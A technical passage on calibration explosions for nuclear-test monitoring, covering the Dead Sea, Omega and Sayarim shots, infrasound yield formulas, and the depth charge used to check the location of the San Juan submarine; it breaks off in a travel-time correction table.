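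Before a shot, crews also set up extra recorders, since the permanent stations may be too sparse to show how the waves change with distance. *Waveform Data Information Product* (Kim, 1998) describes the preparations for Omega-1. One crew covered the first 20 kilometres, and another covered the range from about 100 to 1,000 kilometres with eight permanent stations, a 21-sensor array and several temporary sites. The station at Talgar, about 700 kilometres to the south, missed the explosion because of a hard-disk error. One of Israel's two IMS stations supplied no recording of the first Dead Sea shot, but when shots are fired in a series, a station that misses one can record another.

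Finally, the organisers release the true values. The Israeli institute sent out its data within a few days, but others can introduce mistakes when they copy the figures. Rodgers, Myers and colleagues, in *Analysis of the November 1999 Dead Sea Calibration Shots*, list the second shot at 13:59:52.21, six seconds before the organisers' time. Their residuals for the two larger shots are very similar, so the error is probably only in the printed table, but anyone who relied on it would misjudge every travel time by six seconds. The same table gives the charges in kilograms of TNT, which overstates the largest by about a quarter. Михайлова and colleagues give two sets of firing times for Omega-2 and Omega-3, about 0.2 seconds apart, which is many times the timing error of a well-run shot.

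### The Dead Sea: a close location and a signal the software missed

Stations detected the largest Dead Sea shot at greater distances than its organisers had predicted. Eight IMS stations recorded it, according to *Dead Sea gives life to a unique seismic calibration experiment* (Gitterman and Shapira, 2001). The Center for Monitoring Research, which ran the prototype IDC in Arlington, Virginia, located the shot 2.3 kilometres from its true position and estimated its magnitude at 3.9.

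Other estimates of the magnitude on the same scale were 4.1, from the Geophysical Institute of Israel, and 3.6, which Rodgers and colleagues obtained from one station in northern Israel. Knowing the charge doesn't show which magnitude is right, because magnitude measures the waves and not the energy released, but it does allow researchers to test estimates of relative size. Rodgers and colleagues estimated the two smaller charges by comparing their low-frequency waves at the same station with those from the largest. They got 570 and 2,036 kilograms, and the true values were 500 and 2,060.

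Accounts also give different but compatible figures for how far away the shot was recorded. Gitterman and Shapira's earlier report says over 2,500 kilometres beyond Israel's borders. Their 2001 article gives the record distance, more than 5,000 kilometres, at PDYAR, an array in Russia. The treaty's station list places Peleduy, the site that matches this code, about 6,300 kilometres from the Dead Sea. The earlier report's figure probably refers to GERESS, an array in Bavaria that is also a primary IMS station. *Detection and Location of the Dead Sea Shots Using Advanced Processing Techniques*, by Pinsky, Shapira and colleagues, puts GERESS at 2,400 kilometres in its text, but the angular distance in its table, 23.84°, corresponds to 2,650 kilometres.

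Even the simplest detector picked up the explosion at stations within 500 kilometres. At many stations beyond 800 kilometres, including an array in Turkey, Pinsky and colleagues could not extract any signal. Distance alone does not explain which stations detected the explosion, and since the explosion was the same for every station, the remaining differences must come from the path of the seismic waves, the noise or the station itself.

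GERESS was a borderline case. Its routine automatic processing missed the shot. Pinsky and colleagues found the signal after noticing that most of its power lay between 0.8 and 1.5 hertz and filtering out the rest. They also tried a more elaborate way of combining the array's 25 channels. An ordinary beam gives every channel equal weight. The adaptive filter first measures the noise just before the signal and then weights the channels at each frequency by

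w = H\*F⁻¹ / (H\*F⁻¹H)

H contains the phase shifts that a wave from the chosen direction would have at each sensor, and H\* is its conjugate transpose. F describes how strong the noise is at each sensor and how much of it the sensors share. The weights let the expected wave through unchanged while suppressing as much noise as possible. If the noise is equally strong at every sensor and uncorrelated between sensors, the formula reduces to the ordinary beam. The adaptive filter did only slightly better than the beam here, so the choice of frequency band seems to have mattered more.

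Once they had a signal, they could estimate where it came from and how fast it crossed the array.

| Method at GERESS | Frequency band | Direction | Apparent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the true position | – | 128.5° | 12.15 km/s |
| IDC beam | Narrow | 127° | 10 km/s |
| Conventional array analysis | 0.8–1.8 Hz | 132.5° | 12.3 km/s |
| Conventional array analysis | 1.1–1.4 Hz | 128.3° | 15.5 km/s |
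| Adaptive array analysis | 0.8–1.5 Hz | 126.9° | 10.0 km/s |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.1–1.4 Hz | 129.9° | 15.4 km/s |
| Maximum likelihood | Unfiltered | 135.3° | 12.7 km/s |

The directions are accurate enough to link the signal to the Dead Sea, but not to locate the explosion, since an error of 4° at this distance is about 180 kilometres on the ground. The speeds are less accurate. Pinsky and colleagues claim their adaptive method is accurate to within 1 kilometre per second, but it missed the expected value by about 2 kilometres per second.

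Because so many stations were close by, researchers could also use the shots to test location methods. Rodgers and colleagues used each of the two larger explosions, about 130 metres apart, to correct the location of the other. They tried a separate time correction for each station and a smooth surface fitted through all the corrections.

| Mislocation | Second shot | Third shot |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.2 km | 5.4 km |
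| Separate correction for each station | 5.4 km | 3.1 km |
| Smoothed corrections | 0.5 km | 2.5 km |

The waves from the two shots travelled through practically the same rock, so a correction from one should have suited the other almost perfectly. Rodgers and colleagues blame inconsistent readings of weak arrivals for the failures. A station's correction based on a single shot includes that shot's reading error, which smoothing over neighbouring stations reduces. The two shots were fired at almost the same place, yet their uncorrected locations from regional stations were off by 2.2 and 5.4 kilometres, so the prototype centre's error of only 2.3 kilometres may be partly luck.

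Pinsky and colleagues tested an automatic locator that placed the three shots within 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 kilometres of their true positions. An analyst using the institute's usual model of the crust was off by 3.9, 1.5 and 1.3 kilometres. The comparison favours the locator, though, because the team had fitted its crustal model to arrivals from the same three explosions. The locator also put the third shot 5 kilometres deep, although the charge had hung 70 metres below the surface.

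Most of the Jordanian stations recorded the waves about 0.7 seconds later than the fitted model predicted. Pinsky and colleagues suspected either different rock on the far side of the Dead Sea fault or a problem with the stations' clocks, and left these readings out of the fit. They could detect the delay because they knew the firing time, but they would still have had to check the clocks to find the cause.

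### Omega: a tenth of a kiloton under an old test site

Omega-1 tested the network with one tenth of the energy that the treaty's negotiators had used to compare network designs. *Putting nuclear-test monitoring to the test* (Douglas, Bowers and colleagues, 1999) reports that stations up to 88° away, or about 9,800 kilometres, recorded its short-period waves. That is roughly the distance from Degelen to central Australia, and Physics World's *Nuclear monitoring network passes first test* lists Australia among the places that detected the explosion.

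According to the same article, the prototype IDC located the shot to within 12 kilometres. The article wrongly describes the treaty as permitting explosions below one kiloton, so its figure deserves some caution. If the figure is right, the largest circular inspection area the protocol allows, centred on the computed location, would have included the tunnel with less than 6 kilometres to spare. The shot was fired at a test site whose explosions seismologists had been recording since the 1960s.

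Identification is harder than location at this size. For the same P-wave strength, shallow earthquakes usually produce stronger surface waves than explosions do, so the protocol lists the ratio between surface-wave and P-wave strength among the measurements the IDC may use to screen events. But a small earthquake's surface waves can disappear in the noise, so their absence shows only that they were below some limit. Physics World made a stronger claim, that the absence of surface waves from Omega-1 at a Russian station near the test site proved the source was not an earthquake. Douglas and colleagues concluded more cautiously that the seismograms were enough to call the event suspicious and, if the treaty had been in force, could have led a State to demand an inspection.

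The network detected Omega-1 and did reasonably well at identifying it, but the conditions were easy. Physics World notes that the rock of Kazakhstan carries seismic waves unusually well, and that a state could muffle a much larger explosion by setting it off in a cavern.

Omega-2 and Omega-3 were fired within about 35 metres of each other and some 2.4 kilometres from Omega-1. All three calibrated nearly the same paths, so the later shots added precision more than coverage. Before Omega-2, Kazakh geophysicists surveyed the surrounding rock to provide a baseline for measuring how the explosion changed it. They set off sixteen one-kilogram charges near the surface and recorded them with 24 sensors in the tunnel wall. Ellefsen and Leith could use only 222 of the 384 recordings, but these showed wave speeds mostly between 4.0 and 5.15 kilometres per second, with two slower zones.

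Михайлова and colleagues built travel-time tables for Kazakhstan from the Omega shots, smaller explosions nearby and archived records of nuclear tests. For known explosions, epicentres computed with these tables were on average 12.5 kilometres closer to the true ones than those computed with IASPEI-91. The gain could well be smaller for events elsewhere in the country, because the explosions used to build the tables were at this test site.

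When the researchers compared their measurements with the standard table, IASPEI-91, they also found that two groups of programs used at data centres contained different versions of it for distances up to about 1,500 kilometres. The measurements agreed fairly well with one version and clearly disagreed with the other. The IDC investigated after the researchers reported the discrepancy.

### Whether a shot is worth the trouble

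If the error in a GT5 earthquake's location follows a normal distribution and is equally likely in every direction, the typical error along any one path is about 2 kilometres, or a quarter of a second of travel time at 8 kilometres per second. An analyst's error in reading the arrival time is often as large. About half a dozen GT5 earthquakes with independent errors would therefore measure a path at least as well as one perfectly surveyed shot, and they are usually far easier to find.

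A calibration shot also has a known size and a firing time that does not depend on an assumed depth. The known time gives the absolute travel time, not just the differences between stations. A shot can reveal an error that all the earthquakes in a region share, and it can provide a reference event where earthquakes are rare or local stations are too few for a GT5 grade. A sensible programme would use a few shots to anchor a region and earthquakes to fill in the paths between them.

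Even a few calibration shots can be hard to arrange. The six shots covered two places, and both series depended on outside help. US threat-reduction money paid for Omega-2. Israel and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency shared the cost of the Dead Sea experiment, which its organisers considered cost-efficient. The organisers also needed a report on the possible environmental impact, help from the army and police, and American diplomacy. According to Lawrence Livermore, the first two Dead Sea shots served largely to show that the third would not harm people, property or the environment. The institute later fired charges at Sayarim, in the Negev desert, mainly to calibrate stations that record sound in the air.

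The Dead Sea shots were announced in advance, so neighbouring countries had time to prepare their stations. Jordan and Israel, which lie on opposite sides of the lake, could pool recordings from stations surrounding the source. Without the announcement, a magnitude 4 explosion in that region might have caused alarm.

But an announcement also makes the network look better than it would against a secret test. At GERESS, Pinsky and colleagues knew when the P wave should arrive and from which direction. One of their tests checked overlapping windows that started half a second apart, with a 1% false-alarm rate per window. Noise alone should trigger an average of about 0.5 windows in the 26 seconds they plotted around the expected arrival, and about 1,700 in a full day, though neighbouring ones would merge into fewer alarms. A method that can confirm a signal at a known time may therefore be useless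 for finding one at an unknown time. The researchers who studied Omega-1 also knew when to expect it.

Advance notice of a shot matters little for measuring travel times. It helps an analyst find a weak arrival, although it may tempt them to mark it at the time the travel-time table predicts. The notice matters a great deal when someone cites the same shot as evidence of what the network can detect. The automatic event list is the fairest record for that purpose, because the detector applies the same thresholds whether or not anyone has announced a shot. The number of stations that recorded the largest Dead Sea explosion, eight, is a weaker measure because analysts may have searched for some of those signals.

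Organisers could go further and withhold the time and place from the analysts until the IDC has published its bulletin. The protocol would allow this, since it calls for notice only of blasts of 300 tonnes or more, and for advance notice only if possible. The governments concerned would still have to know beforehand, and crews would need the schedule to set up extra recorders, so organisers could withhold the details only from the IDC.

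## Calibration explosions for sound in the air and the sea

Seismologists can still use the Dead Sea shots of 1999 for calibration, because the rock that carried their waves has hardly changed. The air over the same region changes within hours, which makes calibration harder for the treaty's infrasound stations. These stations can detect a large explosion thousands of kilometres away. Gibbons, Kværna and Näsholm (2019), in *Characterization of the Infrasonic Wavefield from Repeating Seismo-Acoustic Events*, consider one explosion essentially enough to calibrate a given seismic network. For infrasound, they want explosions at many times, to sample as many states of the atmosphere as possible.

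### How the wind steers sound

Sound bends towards air in which it travels more slowly. Its effective speed in a given direction is the speed of sound, which rises with temperature, plus the wind speed in that direction. At the ground, in air at 15°C, sound travels at 340 metres per second. The air is colder higher up, so a sound wave that starts out almost level bends upwards. The air is warmer again at about 50 kilometres, in the stratosphere, but sound still travels at only 330 metres per second there in the standard atmosphere.

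A tailwind of more than 10 metres per second makes up the difference. The wave then turns back to the ground, bounces and repeats the trip, and can travel thousands of kilometres with little loss. Against a headwind of 10 metres per second, the effective speed is 320 metres per second, so most of the wave continues upwards, where the thin air absorbs much of the sound.

Even downwind, the sound skips a stretch of ground before it first comes back down. In *Incorporating numerical modeling into estimates of the detection capability of the IMS*, Le Pichon, Ceranna and Vergoz (2012) used computer simulations to estimate the width of this shadow zone at 180 kilometres, give or take 50.

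Over the Negev desert in southern Israel, the strong winds at altitudes of 40 to 60 kilometres blow steadily from east to west in spring and summer. In autumn and winter they usually blow from west to east, but sudden stratospheric warmings can make their direction uncertain. A station west of the desert may therefore record an explosion in August and miss an identical one in January.

### Three explosions at Sayarim

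The Geophysical Institute of Israel, which had fired the Dead Sea shots, tested this with three explosions on the ground at the Sayarim Military Range in the Negev. The US Army Space and Missile Defense Command sponsored the one in August 2009, and the institute and the CTBTO jointly organised the two in January 2011. Coyne, Given and colleagues acknowledged in *Infrasound Calibration in the Eastern Mediterranean* (2011) that the CTBTO's routine infrasound analysis was still at an early stage and that its staff were only then assembling a set of ground-truth events.

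| | 26 August 2009 | 24 January 2011 | 26 January 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive | 81.7 tonnes | 10.2 tonnes | 102.1 tonnes |
| Firing time (GMT) | 06:31:54.00 | 13:17:53.80 | 07:17:42.44 |
| Yield from blast impulse (TNT) | 96 tonnes | 7.5 tonnes | 78 tonnes |
| Farthest recording | About 3,500 km, north-west | Far to the east | 6,250 km, east |
| IMS infrasound stations that recorded it | Germany, Tunisia | – | Kazakhstan, Russia, Mongolia |

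To calibrate infrasound stations, the institute wanted as much of the explosion's energy as possible to go into the air rather than the ground. *Sayarim Infrasound Calibration Explosion* (Gitterman, 2010) describes how the team built the 2009 charge. They stacked 315-kilogram barrels of cast explosive into a pyramid 5.5 metres high on a base less than 6 metres wide, and filled the gaps with bags of loose explosive. Upside-down mines beneath the pyramid started the detonation at the bottom, so that it ran upwards.

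The design seems to have worked. The crater had a radius of 13.5 metres, compared with 21.3 metres in an earlier US Army test that used 91 tonnes of TNT on similar soft ground. The seismic magnitude was 2.5, below the expected 2.7 to 2.8.

For the 2011 shots, the team used bags of ANFO, a mixture of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil, with a similar arrangement of mines. Gitterman, Given and colleagues report in *Large-Scale Controlled Surface Explosions at Sayarim, Israel, at Different Weather Patterns* that many people watching the larger shot from about 9 kilometres away heard two booms less than a second apart and thought there had been two explosions. Pressure records showed that the second boom was a weaker shock that follows the main one in any large blast.

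### Measuring the yield on site

As at the Dead Sea, the weight of the explosive was only a rough guide to the yield. The team therefore set up a line of six pressure gauges 100 to 600 metres from each of the two large charges. When a blast wave passes a gauge, the pressure jumps, falls back to normal and then drops below normal for a while. The peak pressure is the height of the jump. The impulse is the area under the pressure curve until the pressure first returns to normal, so it depends on both the peak pressure and how long the high pressure lasts.

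A US government spreadsheet converts each of these measurements into the weight of TNT that would have produced it. The 2009 blast knocked over the nearest gauge, so Gitterman used the other five.

| Quantity measured in 2009 | Range over five gauges (tonnes of TNT) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pressure | 123–164 | 152 |
| Duration of the high pressure | 33–67 | 54 |
| Impulse | 92–101 | 96 |

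The three averages differ by almost a factor of three. Gitterman takes the impulse as the most reliable because it sums the whole pressure curve, whereas the peak is a single point. The data support this choice, since the impulse estimates differ by less than 10% between gauges and the duration estimates by a factor of two, but the gauges could all share an error. In January 2011, with a different explosive, the peak pressure also gave a yield about 1.6 times that from the impulse, so the mismatch probably comes from the upward-firing design or the spreadsheet rather than chance.

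The 2009 yield was about 18% more than the weight of explosive. The 2011 yields were 7.5 and 78 tonnes, lower than the expected 8.6 and 86. Gitterman and Given's team attribute the shortfall to uneven charges with air gaps. They describe the smaller yield as about 25% below expectation, but by their figures it was 13% below. *Overview of the 2009 and 2011 Sayarim Infrasound Calibration Experiments* (Fee, Waxler and colleagues, 2013) gives nearly the same yields, with 96.0 tonnes for 2009 and 7.4 and 76.8 tonnes for 2011.

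### One place in summer and in winter

The two large charges stood about 30 metres apart and had similar yields, so most of the difference in where stations recorded them must come from conditions in the air. The organisers chose a day and time with favourable winds for the August shot, and its signals travelled west and north-west. In January, no station at regional distances to the west recorded either shot, but signals from the larger one reached Mongolia.

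The comparison is slightly uneven because there were no temporary arrays to the east in 2009. The only evidence that little sound went that way is that no IMS station there detected the explosion. For 2011, the organisers put about twenty temporary arrays in 13 countries, from France to Oman, and surrounded the site as fully as they could because winter winds are unreliable. Every working array to the east recorded the larger shot except the one in Djibouti, which lies mostly to the south.

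The season alone doesn't reliably predict where the sound will travel, because the winds can change within weeks. A sudden stratospheric warming had disturbed them that winter, and they settled into a strong eastward flow only just before the January shots. Gitterman and colleagues think that a week earlier the signals would probably have reached stations across both Europe and the Middle East. A calibration based on those recordings would have shown much less difference between east and west, and it would have been just as correct for that day.

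Winds lower in the atmosphere also affect the sound. On 26 January, pressures 10 and 20 kilometres south of the explosion were up to four times those at the same distances to the east. A weather balloon launched an hour before the explosion measured a wind blowing towards the south and south-east, strongest at a height of about 1.8 kilometres. This wind kept sound travelling in that direction near the ground. No similar wind was blowing two days earlier.

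Because the organisers knew the source, they could also use the recordings to check the weather data. Fee and colleagues calculated where and when the sound should have arrived, and their calculations for 2009 predicted one set of arrivals well. Several arrays also recorded a second set, slower and higher in frequency, that the calculations had not predicted. They attribute these arrivals to features of the upper air too small for the atmospheric models to include. If the explosion had been unknown, an analyst might instead have concluded that its estimated time or place was wrong.

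### A yield three to five times too high

The 2009 shot exposed a serious error in how analysts estimated yield from distant recordings. On-site gauges gave a yield of 96 tonnes. In a trial at the IDC, analysts applied several published formulas to the signals from the German and Tunisian stations and obtained 300 to 500 tonnes.

One of the formulas came from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. It relied mostly on explosions of 24 to 4,880 tons of ANFO at the White Sands Missile Range between 1981 and 1993:

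P = 5945.7 × (R / √(2W))^(−1.4072)

Here P is the difference between the signal's highest and lowest pressure, in pascals, R is the distance in kilometres, and W is the yield in kilotons. A tailwind strengthens the signal, so analysts first multiply the measured amplitude by 10^(−0.019v), where v is the wind speed along the path at an altitude of 50 kilometres, in metres per second.

A station at Mount Meron in northern Israel, 340 kilometres from the shot, measured 4.23 pascals. Gitterman took the wind to be 15 metres per second, so the correction factor was 0.52 and the corrected amplitude 2.19 pascals. Solving the formula for the yield gives

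W = ½ × (P × R^1.4072 / 5945.7)^1.42

These values give a W of 0.76 kilotons, or 760 tonnes, nearly eight times the yield measured on site. Other stations in Israel also recorded amplitudes above the Los Alamos curve, mostly by a factor of three to five.

The exponent of 1.42 magnifies errors in amplitude, since doubling the amplitude multiplies the estimated yield by 2.7. The IDC's estimates from the two distant stations therefore correspond to amplitudes only 2.2 to 3.2 times what the formula predicts for 96 tonnes.

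An error in the wind has a similar effect. If the true tailwind is 10 metres per second stronger than the analyst assumes, the estimated yield is 1.9 times too high. Underestimating the tailwind by 18 to 27 metres per second would explain all of the IDC's error. An error that large is plausible, because Le Pichon and colleagues note that small-scale disturbances missing from the weather data can reach 10 to 20 metres per second at 50 kilometres.

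Researchers have offered different explanations. Gitterman suspects that the charge sent more energy upwards than sideways, because both the pressure gauges and the Israeli stations recorded unusually high peaks. But he also reports that other researchers, who measured the wind differently, found that amplitudes at distant stations closely matched the Los Alamos formula. Both explanations could be right if the shape of the blast mattered more nearby and the wind mattered more at a distance. The frequency filter that analysts apply before reading the amplitude cannot be responsible for the high peaks, because it removes part of the signal and cut the peak by 33% to 53% at an array in Cyprus.

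The wind correction itself is also flawed. In Le Pichon and colleagues' 2012 simulations, a tailwind strong enough to turn the sound back to the ground made a large difference, but at distances beyond about 1,000 kilometres, any further increase in the wind hardly mattered. The Los Alamos correction, however, grows exponentially with the wind. If it is about right for average winds, it will correct too little when a moderate tailwind already returns most of the sound, and the estimated yield will be too high. In very strong winds it will correct too much, and the estimate will be too low. This fits the error of August 2009, when the stratospheric wind was only moderately strong.

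An overestimate of this size could mislead a government into thinking that a 96-tonne blast was above the treaty's 300-tonne notification threshold and should have been reported.

### Better estimates from the period and from simulations

The period of the sound wave, the time between successive peaks, depends less on the wind. It grows with the size of the blast. A US Air Force formula, derived from atmospheric nuclear tests in Nevada and doubled for chemical explosives, relates the yield Y in tons to the period T in seconds:

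Y = 2 × 2.63 × T^3.34

Stations in Israel and Cyprus, 154 to 576 kilometres away, recorded an average period of 2.60 seconds, which gives a yield of 128 tons. That is a third too high, but much closer than the estimates from the amplitude formulas. However, the formula raises the period, T, to a large power, so a 10% error in the period becomes a 37% error in the yield. One station measured 3.0 seconds, which alone would have given 206 tons.

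Le Pichon and colleagues tackled the amplitude problem by simulating how sound spreads through the atmosphere. They ran 9,120 simulations, covering 6 frequencies, 38 wind strengths and 40 random patterns of small-scale disturbance, and fitted one formula to the results:

A = 10^(αR/20) / R + R^β / (1 + 10^((δ − R)/σ))

A is the pressure at R kilometres as a fraction of the pressure at 1 kilometre. The first term describes sound that travels directly and fades in the shadow zone. The second describes sound that comes back down from high in the atmosphere, and it becomes important at about δ, the 180-kilometre width of the shadow zone. Both α and σ depend on frequency.

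The value of β depends on the wind. It is about −0.92 with a tailwind at all the frequencies tested, and about −1.78 with a headwind between 0.8 and 3.2 hertz. In that range, sound should therefore be about 380 times weaker upwind than downwind at 1,000 kilometres. At 0.1 hertz, β is roughly −1 upwind, and the difference is less than a factor of two.

Larger explosions produce lower-frequency sound, which wind should affect less. By the Air Force formula, without the doubling, the sound of a one-kiloton nuclear explosion has a period of about 6 seconds, or 0.17 hertz, compared with about 0.4 hertz for the 2009 shot. The wind may therefore steer the sound of such a test less strongly than it steered the sound of the Sayarim shots.

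*Towards an enhanced picture of the detection capability of the IMS infrasound* (Le Pichon, Vergoz and colleagues, 2010) describes an early version of this approach. Gitterman reports that it gave about 100 tonnes when applied to the Tunisian recording.

| Basis of the estimate for 26 August 2009 | Yield (tonnes of TNT) |
|---|---|
| Depth of the crater | About 30 |
| Radius of the crater | 63 |
| Impulse at the gauges | 96 |
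| Simulation-based method, Tunisian station | About 100 |
| Period of the sound, Israel and Cyprus | 128 |
| Amplitude formulas tried at the IDC | 300–500 |

The match with the gauges is encouraging but weak evidence for the new method. It rests on one station, and the size of the charge was already known. The 2012 formula also fits its own simulations only to within about a factor of ten. A convincing test would apply a fixed method to several later explosions before anyone revealed their yields.

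### Quarries, accidents and a volcano

Purpose-made explosions are too expensive to fire every week, so Gibbons and colleagues recommend using repeated explosions at quarries and military sites. Explosions at one spot, such as the yearly destruction of old ammunition at Hukkakero in Finland, produce nearly identical seismic signals because the ground stays the same. Analysts recognise the signal, work out the firing time and check whether sound arrives at an infrasound station minutes later. They learn about the atmosphere even when no sound arrives.

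The explosion's location can be less exact than in seismology. An error of 5 kilometres shifts the arrival by only about 15 seconds, out of the nearly one hour that sound takes to travel 1,000 kilometres through the air. Satellite images of a quarry are often enough to locate a blast there.

Gibbons and colleagues review several such collections. At Kurchatov in Kazakhstan, researchers detected sound from only about 10% of the blasts at a quarry 250 kilometres to the north-west, and all of these were in winter, when the high-altitude wind blows towards the east. Another group followed more than 1,000 blasts at one South Korean quarry over two years. The average speed of sound returning from the stratosphere hardly varied over the sea to the east, but it rose and fell with the seasons over land to the west. An analyst who ignored this cycle would get the source's location wrong. Yield was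 harder to estimate. Researchers studying blasts at an iron mine in Minnesota found no reliable relation between the sound recorded in Canada and the amount of explosive the mine had declared.

Sayarim has become such a repeating source because the Israeli army destroys ammunition there in summer and winter, in amounts of up to 40 tonnes. Ben Horin (2021), in *Seismoacoustic observation of surface explosions in Israel region*, proposes to estimate the yields by comparison with the 2009 and 2011 shots and publish a list of calibration events. He also found that on 20 May 2019 three explosions of roughly 10, 20 and 22 tonnes went off within about two minutes, and that the IDC's reviewed bulletin lists them as one event. Anyone calibrating a yield formula with that entry would need to know which of the three blasts made the signal, and without local stations they might not realise that there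 were three.

Large accidental explosions are useful because they are stronger than most deliberate shots. Researchers have used the explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005 and of an Antares rocket in Virginia in October 2014. They knew the exact locations and could take the times from witnesses or video. But no one had weighed or arranged the explosive beforehand, so accidents are better for checking arrival times than for checking yield formulas.

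In February 2013, a meteorite broke up over Chelyabinsk in Russia with an estimated yield of 500 kilotons, the most energetic event the infrasound network had yet recorded. Pilger, Ceranna and colleagues (2015) used it to study why some stations detect an event and others don't. Only 20 of the 42 stations then operating recorded it, although it released about 5,000 times as much energy as the 2009 Sayarim shot.

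In the most recent work, *Statistical Models for Infrasonic Propagation*, Le Pichon, Hupe and colleagues (2025) concluded that the 2012 formula had underestimated how strong the stratospheric winds can be. To build a new formula, they took weather data from the sites of 53 stations, four times a day on one day of each month of 2022, and in four directions. From these 10,176 atmospheric profiles they derived a smaller representative set for the simulations. They then checked the resulting formula, which covers distances up to 4,000 kilometres, against several years of eruptions at Mount Etna in Sicily. Instruments near the crater had measured each sound's initial strength, so the team could compare how much it weakened along the way with the prediction.

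Calculations using the new formula and the measured noise at each station indicate that at least two stations would detect an explosion of about 500 tonnes, half the network's design target of one kiloton, at any time of year. But the size of the smallest detectable explosion can vary tenfold between seasons, and even within half a day. The stations that recorded the far smaller Sayarim shots were downwind, so the network can detect explosions that small when the wind is favorable, but not necessarily at other times.

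### The deep sound channel

The speed of sound varies less in the sea than in the air. Warming water by 1°C changes it by a few metres per second out of about 1,500. The high-altitude winds over Sayarim in January 2011, by contrast, reached 80 metres per second, almost a quarter of the speed of sound in air.

In most of the ocean, sound travels slowest some hundreds of metres to a kilometre down. It travels faster above that depth because the water is warmer, and faster below because the pressure is greater. Sound bends towards the slow layer from both sides, and much of it stays in this deep sound channel, avoiding the losses from hitting the surface and the seabed. The treaty's six hydrophone stations have their underwater microphones in the channel, mostly in two groups of three on opposite sides of an island. Differences in arrival time within a group give the direction of the source.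 The other five hydroacoustic stations are seismometers near the coast, which record underwater sound after it has turned into ground vibration.

With so few stations, an event may have only one or two useful recordings. According to *Reducing ambiguity in hydroacoustic triangulation through consideration of three-dimensional propagation features* (Dall'Osto, 2019), analysts can determine both the time and place of an event with three stations, or the place with two if they know the time. With one station, they have the direction and may be able to estimate the distance from how much the sound has spread out in time. Echoes from islands and underwater slopes can act as extra stations.

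Naval explosions can serve as known sources at sea. The US Navy set off large charges off Florida in tests, including some in 2008 and 2016. Seismic stations around the world and hydrophones near Ascension Island recorded the explosions. The Navy released the positions of several of them, and seismologists used these to locate others more accurately where the Navy had not released the positions.

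### A depth charge to check the search for the *San Juan*

On 15 November 2017, the Argentine navy lost contact with its submarine *San Juan* in the South Atlantic. The IDC's automatic processing had listed no event that might explain the loss. Analysts then searched the recordings and found a short, sharp signal at hydrophone stations near Ascension Island and the Crozet Islands, about 6,000 and 7,700 kilometres away. CTBTO gave the Argentine authorities a time of 13:51 GMT and a position of 46.12° south, 59.69° west, near the submarine's last known position.

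The navy needed to know whether two such distant stations could locate an event there. On 1 December, one of its aircraft dropped a depth charge equivalent to 102 kilograms of TNT, about 55 kilometres from the position CTBTO had given. Both stations recorded it clearly.

Using only the hydrophones, CTBTO's analysts placed the charge 39 kilometres from the announced drop point. This was a good result, since at 6,000 kilometres an error of one degree in direction shifts a position by about 90 kilometres. But the estimate was still far from precise, with a 90% error ellipse covering 37,212 square kilometres, 37 times the largest area the treaty allows for an on-site inspection.

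A year after the loss, searchers found the wreck at a depth of about 900 metres, less than 20 kilometres from CTBTO's position. Acoustics Today's *Utilizing CTBT Hydroacoustic Stations* (2019) puts the accuracy at a thousandth of the distance the sound had travelled, or 6 to 8 kilometres, but the error in CTBTO's own position was closer to a three-hundredth of that distance.

The depth charge was valuable as a check, but it would have been a poor way to correct the submarine's estimated position. Subtracting the depth charge's location error from that position would have given a point at least 19 kilometres from the wreck, because the two location errors differed by at least that much. The correction could hardly have helped, and it might have made the position much worse. The location errors may have differed because the errors in measuring direction were different for the two signals, or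 because the ocean or the Antarctic sea ice along the route to Crozet changed in the two weeks between them. The recorded drop point may also have been slightly off, since no one had surveyed it as the Dead Sea team surveyed theirs.

Data from a land-based seismic station in Argentina later reduced the ellipse for the submarine's location from 33,659 to 748 square kilometres, although the estimated position hardly moved. The analysts could not use the depth charge to test this improved estimate, because none of the seismic stations they examined had detected the explosion.

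Comparing the two signals also gave clues about what had happened to the submarine. An underwater explosion creates a gas bubble that expands, collapses and sends out a second pulse. The delay in seconds is roughly 2.11 × W^(1/3) / (d + 10.1)^(5/6), where W is the charge in kilograms of TNT and d is the depth in metres. For the depth charge, the delay was 0.45 to 0.46 seconds at both stations, which implies that it exploded about 30 metres down. The November signal had an echo after 0.33 to 0.34 seconds, with a slightly shorter delay at Crozet than at Ascension. A bubble should give the same delay in every direction, so the analysts took the difference as evidence against an explosion. Acoustics Today attributes the sound to water pressure crushing the hull as the submarine sank.

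The analysts could not use the charge to work out how much energy the November event had released, even though they knew the charge's size and both sounds had followed nearly the same route. The November signal was stronger, but its source may also have been deeper. In their calculations, lowering a source from 50 to 300 metres, closer to the deep sound channel, raised the sound level at Ascension by about 15 decibels, which is a more than fivefold increase in pressure.

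## Turning known events into corrected travel times

Rock changes far less than air or water, so seismologists can measure how early or late a wave from a known event arrives and apply the same correction to later events nearby, even decades afterwards.

A wave takes 100.0 seconds to travel 800 kilometres at 8.0 kilometres per second, and 97.6 seconds at 8.2. If the travel-time table assumes the slower speed but the wave travels at the faster one, it arrives 2.4 seconds early and the source seems about 20 kilometres too close to the station, which is more than the 17.8-kilometre radius of the largest circular inspection area. Stations on other sides reduce the error, but in the four-station network described earlier it would still move the epicentre by about 10 kilometres.

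Errors of this size are ordinary for Pn, the P wave that runs along the top of the Earth's mantle and usually arrives first at stations up to about 2,000 kilometres away. Myers, Begnaud and colleagues (2009) report in *A crust and upper mantle model of Eurasia and North Africa* that the average error in predicting its travel time is 2.0 to 2.5 seconds, and exceeds 8 seconds in some regions. Waves that reach more distant stations pass through the deeper mantle, where the rock is more uniform, so a single table predicts their arrival times to within about a second. Monitoring agencies still need the nearer stations because these record small events more reliably.

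### One average per station

To apply a correction, the locator adds it to the time from the table:

predicted arrival = t₀ + T(Δ, h) + c

Here t₀ is the origin time, T is the table's travel time for distance Δ and depth h, and c is the correction, which is −2.4 seconds in the example. Each correction has its own σ(model), the error expected to remain after correction, which replaces the table's σ(model).

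The simplest way to find c is to average the residuals of all the known events a station has recorded. This works if every wave reaches the station early or late by a similar amount, for instance because of slow rock directly beneath it. It fails if the delay depends on where the wave came from, as it does at Borovoye in northern Kazakhstan. Richards, Burlacu and Fisk (2002), in *Pn SSSCs for IMS and Surrogate Stations in Asia*, examined 145 Pn arrivals there from nuclear explosions at known locations. The Soviet Union had set off some of these explosions for civil purposes, at sites spread across the country. The second column of the table below gives their figures minus the overall average of −1.56 seconds.

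| Explosions recorded at Borovoye | Mean residual, standard table | After one average correction | After a regional model | After the model and known events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk test site | +0.51 s | +2.07 s | +0.11 s | −0.02 s |
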